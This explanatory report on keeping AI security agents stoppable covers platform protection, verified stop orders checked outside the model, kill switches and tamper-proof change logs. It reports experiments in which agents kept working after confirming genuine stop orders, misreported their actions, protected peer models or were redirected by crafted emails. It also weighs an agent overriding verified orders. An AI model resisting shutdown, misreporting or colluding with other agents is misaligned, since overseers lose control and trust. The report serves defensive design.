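Campbell and colleagues also warn that an agent whose request is refused can't rephrase it as a student can. The agent might leave a machine exposed, without any attacker being involved, and report the job as done. They didn't test whether this happens.

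### Protecting the agent without teaching it to resist

An owner can have the platform make a protective agent hard to stop, as Windows does for protected services. Such a service doesn't have to recognise an attack or try to keep itself running. A platform could likewise keep ordinary accounts and other agents from interfering with an AI agent, without anyone instructing the agent to defend itself.

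Microsoft has adopted part of this idea for agents in general. In Riley's account, the agent can run inside a sandbox, a closed-off space on the computer, while the monitoring runs outside it, so a compromised agent can't switch the monitoring off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". Microsoft sells such systems, but the principle doesn't depend on its products.

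The software record is good evidence that a platform can protect a program better than the program can protect itself. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because antivirus programs have none that could become uncontrollable. The reason to avoid training an agent to resist shutdown comes from the shutdown experiments and from the agent's ability to improvise. An owner can read a platform's list of blocked commands and test each one, but can't check an agent this way because nobody can list everything it might do to stay in service.

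Platforms can fail, as Windows does when an intruder loads a flawed driver, and a critic could argue that an agent that noticed such an attack might save itself. But the agent could respond without resisting shutdown. It could raise an alarm and cut off the affected machine, if its owner had allowed that, and still stop when a verified order arrived.

The platform also needs protection from the agent. If the council gives its agent full administrator privileges, the agent may be able to change the settings meant to restrain it. Microsoft's new controls give an agent only the permissions a task needs, for as long as the task lasts, and never more than those of the person it works for. The last limit is weak when that person is the administrator, so the guard agent's account should have no power over the system that starts and stops it.

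### Checking the order outside the model

A program outside the model can check a signature without reading the sender's explanation. The best evidence for using such checks comes from the stop-order tests on AI agents, in which most models complied much more often when they could have a signature verified. The older practice of using tokens and passphrases also supports these checks.

Verification alone may not be enough, because models in those tests sometimes confirmed that an order to stop was genuine and carried on anyway. A safer design would have the checking program trigger the stop directly instead of leaving the decision to the model.

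Microsoft (2026) describes a feature for Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents, that makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it uses certain tools. The pause works independently of the agent's instructions, so neither a bad instruction nor a clever argument should remove it. In September, Microsoft listed the feature as still in development. A stop order needs the reverse arrangement, in which a person's verified command takes effect without the agent's approval.

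An outside check catches only the problems it is designed to detect. When the BlackCat gang used a stolen code to enter a customer's security console, the order to turn off protection was technically valid. An agent might have noticed that people at the company don't usually turn off protection at night. Such observations are useful, and the agent can report them to a second person without having the power to block the order.

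### A stop the agent cannot influence

An owner also needs a way to stop the agent that works even if the agent is frozen, hijacked or arguing against being stopped. It shouldn't depend on messages to the agent, the agent's own tools, or an account that the agent can disable. Microsoft's admin centre has Stop and Start buttons for some agents built on Foundry, its platform for AI applications. Administrators may have to raise their privileges before using them. A button like this is better than a message asking the agent to stop, provided the agent has no permissions in the admin centre.

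The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence that owners need a way into their systems that doesn't depend on the software guarding them. They probably need the same with AI agents, which can also fail, but the same method may not work. An agent often runs in a vendor's cloud, where the council can't physically reach the machine. The council might instead cancel the agent's credentials on its own systems, so that the agent can't access them even if it keeps running.

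Attackers will target any shutdown mechanism this reliable, as they do the consoles for endpoint protection, and requiring a second person to approve the order would help here too. At the council, that person might have to be the chief executive, who would need no technical knowledge to answer the phone and ask whether the technician really sent the order.

Stopping an agent can leave its work half done. This happens less often with a fixed program, because it takes fewer long chains of actions. If an agent has disconnected 40 laptops, someone has to find out which ones and reconnect them, so the platform should keep a list of the agent's changes where the agent can't edit it. UNU says buyers should ask how an agent's actions can be undone.

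### Reporting attempts and planning for failure

Every attempt to stop or alter a protective agent should trigger a report outside the agent. In endpoint protection, such reports have sometimes led to a quick defence. They are also needed for AI agents because agents in the self-preservation tests sometimes misreported what they had done. The record therefore has to come from the system that carries out the agent's commands.

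Reports can easily become noise. Guardian Agents, for example, may investigate whenever another agent's score changes, and a small office can't read every result. The council could have routine attempts to stop the guard listed in a weekly summary, and have the system phone the technician if an attempt succeeds.

Owners should also assume that someone will eventually take over a protective agent. As with Cortex XDR, an intruder who controls an AI guard could gain its privileges and good reputation. The intruder might not even need a software flaw if a well-written email persuades the agent to treat an attack as maintenance. The known takeovers involved conventional security software, so the comparison with AI agents is partly an analogy. The experiments with false stop orders give it some support, because they show that text can redirect an agent.

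A second agent could guard against the capture of the first, but if both were built on the same model, they could fall for the same email. They might also cooperate in ways their owner didn't intend. According to Riley, Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, gives this as one reason not to trust models fully. Experiments in which models protected their peers also suggest this risk, although the cause of that behavior is still uncertain. Simple software that limits how many accounts anyone can disable in an hour would be a more independent check. In a real attack, such a crude limit might stop the agent too early, so the owner would need a way to raise it.

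The staged release that CrowdStrike adopted after its outage is the clearest precedent for handling faults. A vendor can try a new model or new instructions on a few customers before sending them to everyone. This would catch an agent that misbehaves often in ordinary conditions, but it would be less reliable for one that goes wrong only when a particular email arrives, because a small test group may never receive such an email. The vendor therefore also needs to test hostile and unusual cases deliberately, and to keep the previous version ready to restore.

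### Permission with an end date

In endpoint protection, time limits usually apply to the permission to switch the software off, as in Microsoft's troubleshooting mode. Zeltser's expiry date instead ends the agent's permission to act and returns the decision to a person. The software record supports the idea that temporary permissions in general limit the harm from forgetfulness, but it doesn't show that a guard should lose its powers on a fixed date.

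That could go badly if the date fell in the middle of an attack. The owner can avoid most of the danger by letting the permission for each action lapse separately. The council's agent might lose the power to disable accounts in March but keep reading logs and sending alerts. The system should give notice well before a permission lapses, and the agent should not be able to renew its own permission.

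A busy manager may renew everything without looking, making the renewal date a formality. Zeltser's other trigger, which reopens the decision after particular events, is more useful here. A new model, a wrong lockout or a change of technician would each give the manager something specific to consider. No trial shows that this leads to better decisions, and the case for it rests on ordinary experience with staff passwords and forgotten exceptions.

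### Whether an obedient guard is too easy to disarm

If a protective agent always stops for a verified order, an intruder who steals the means of verification can disarm it in seconds. An agent that used its judgement might refuse. This is a serious objection to building agents that always stop, because ransomware crews put a lot of effort into stopping endpoint protection.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the council issues 20 genuine stop orders a year and an intruder manages to send a verified one every five years. An agent that second-guesses verified orders, and judges both kinds correctly nine times in ten, would refuse two genuine orders a year and block an intruder's order about once every five and a half years. That is roughly 11 wrongful refusals for each intruder it blocks.

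The trade-off could still be worthwhile, because a ransomware attack does far more damage than an hour's delay. But some wrongful refusals would happen while the agent itself was locking staff out or deleting their files. A malfunctioning agent is also less likely to be right about who is trying to stop it. Checking with a second person by phone would catch many of the orders sent with stolen credentials after only a short delay, without letting a faulty agent decide whether it should be stopped.

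The owner can also make stopping the AI agent less useful to an attacker. Ordinary endpoint protection should keep running when the agent stops, so the intruder still has to deal with it. If the agent supervises other agents, the owner could have them pause when it stops. The intruder would then cause an outage but would not leave the other agents running unsupervised. A hospital might be unable to accept that outage, and would need a second supervisor or staff who could take over.

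An agent that obeys verified orders is therefore tolerable only if the organisation has other defences. If a company replaced its endpoint protection with one AI agent and let a single administrator stop it, the objection would be correct. Making the agent harder to persuade would not fix that design.

### Acting at machine speed

The best argument for more autonomy is that attacks have become too fast for people to handle. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days a year earlier, while more recent comparable activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. The example comes from a product announcement, but other companies' ransomware cases support the general point. Attackers usually release ransomware outside business hours, so requiring the council's technician to approve every action would often mean no action until morning.

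Waiting for approval can also do harm, which a cautious owner can overlook. If the agent disconnects a healthy laptop overnight, a clerk may lose half an hour the next day, but if it waits while an intruder spreads from a compromised one, the council may lose its files. For actions that are limited and easy to undo, the agent should usually act first and tell someone afterwards.

Speed is a reason to let an agent start containing an attack without permission, but not to let it continue after a verified order to stop. A person who orders a stop has already had time to decide, and checking the order's signature takes a fraction of a second. Speed also makes being able to stop the agent more important, because an agent that can isolate 40 infected computers in a minute can isolate 40 healthy ones just as quickly.

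Microsoft advises customers to begin with low-risk uses and expand automation as their confidence grows. That advice is sound if their confidence is based on how the agent has performed at their own site, including in drills where someone stops the agent halfway through a task. The council could run a drill on a quiet afternoon, with the technician stopping the agent and the chief executive checking that the laptops come back online.
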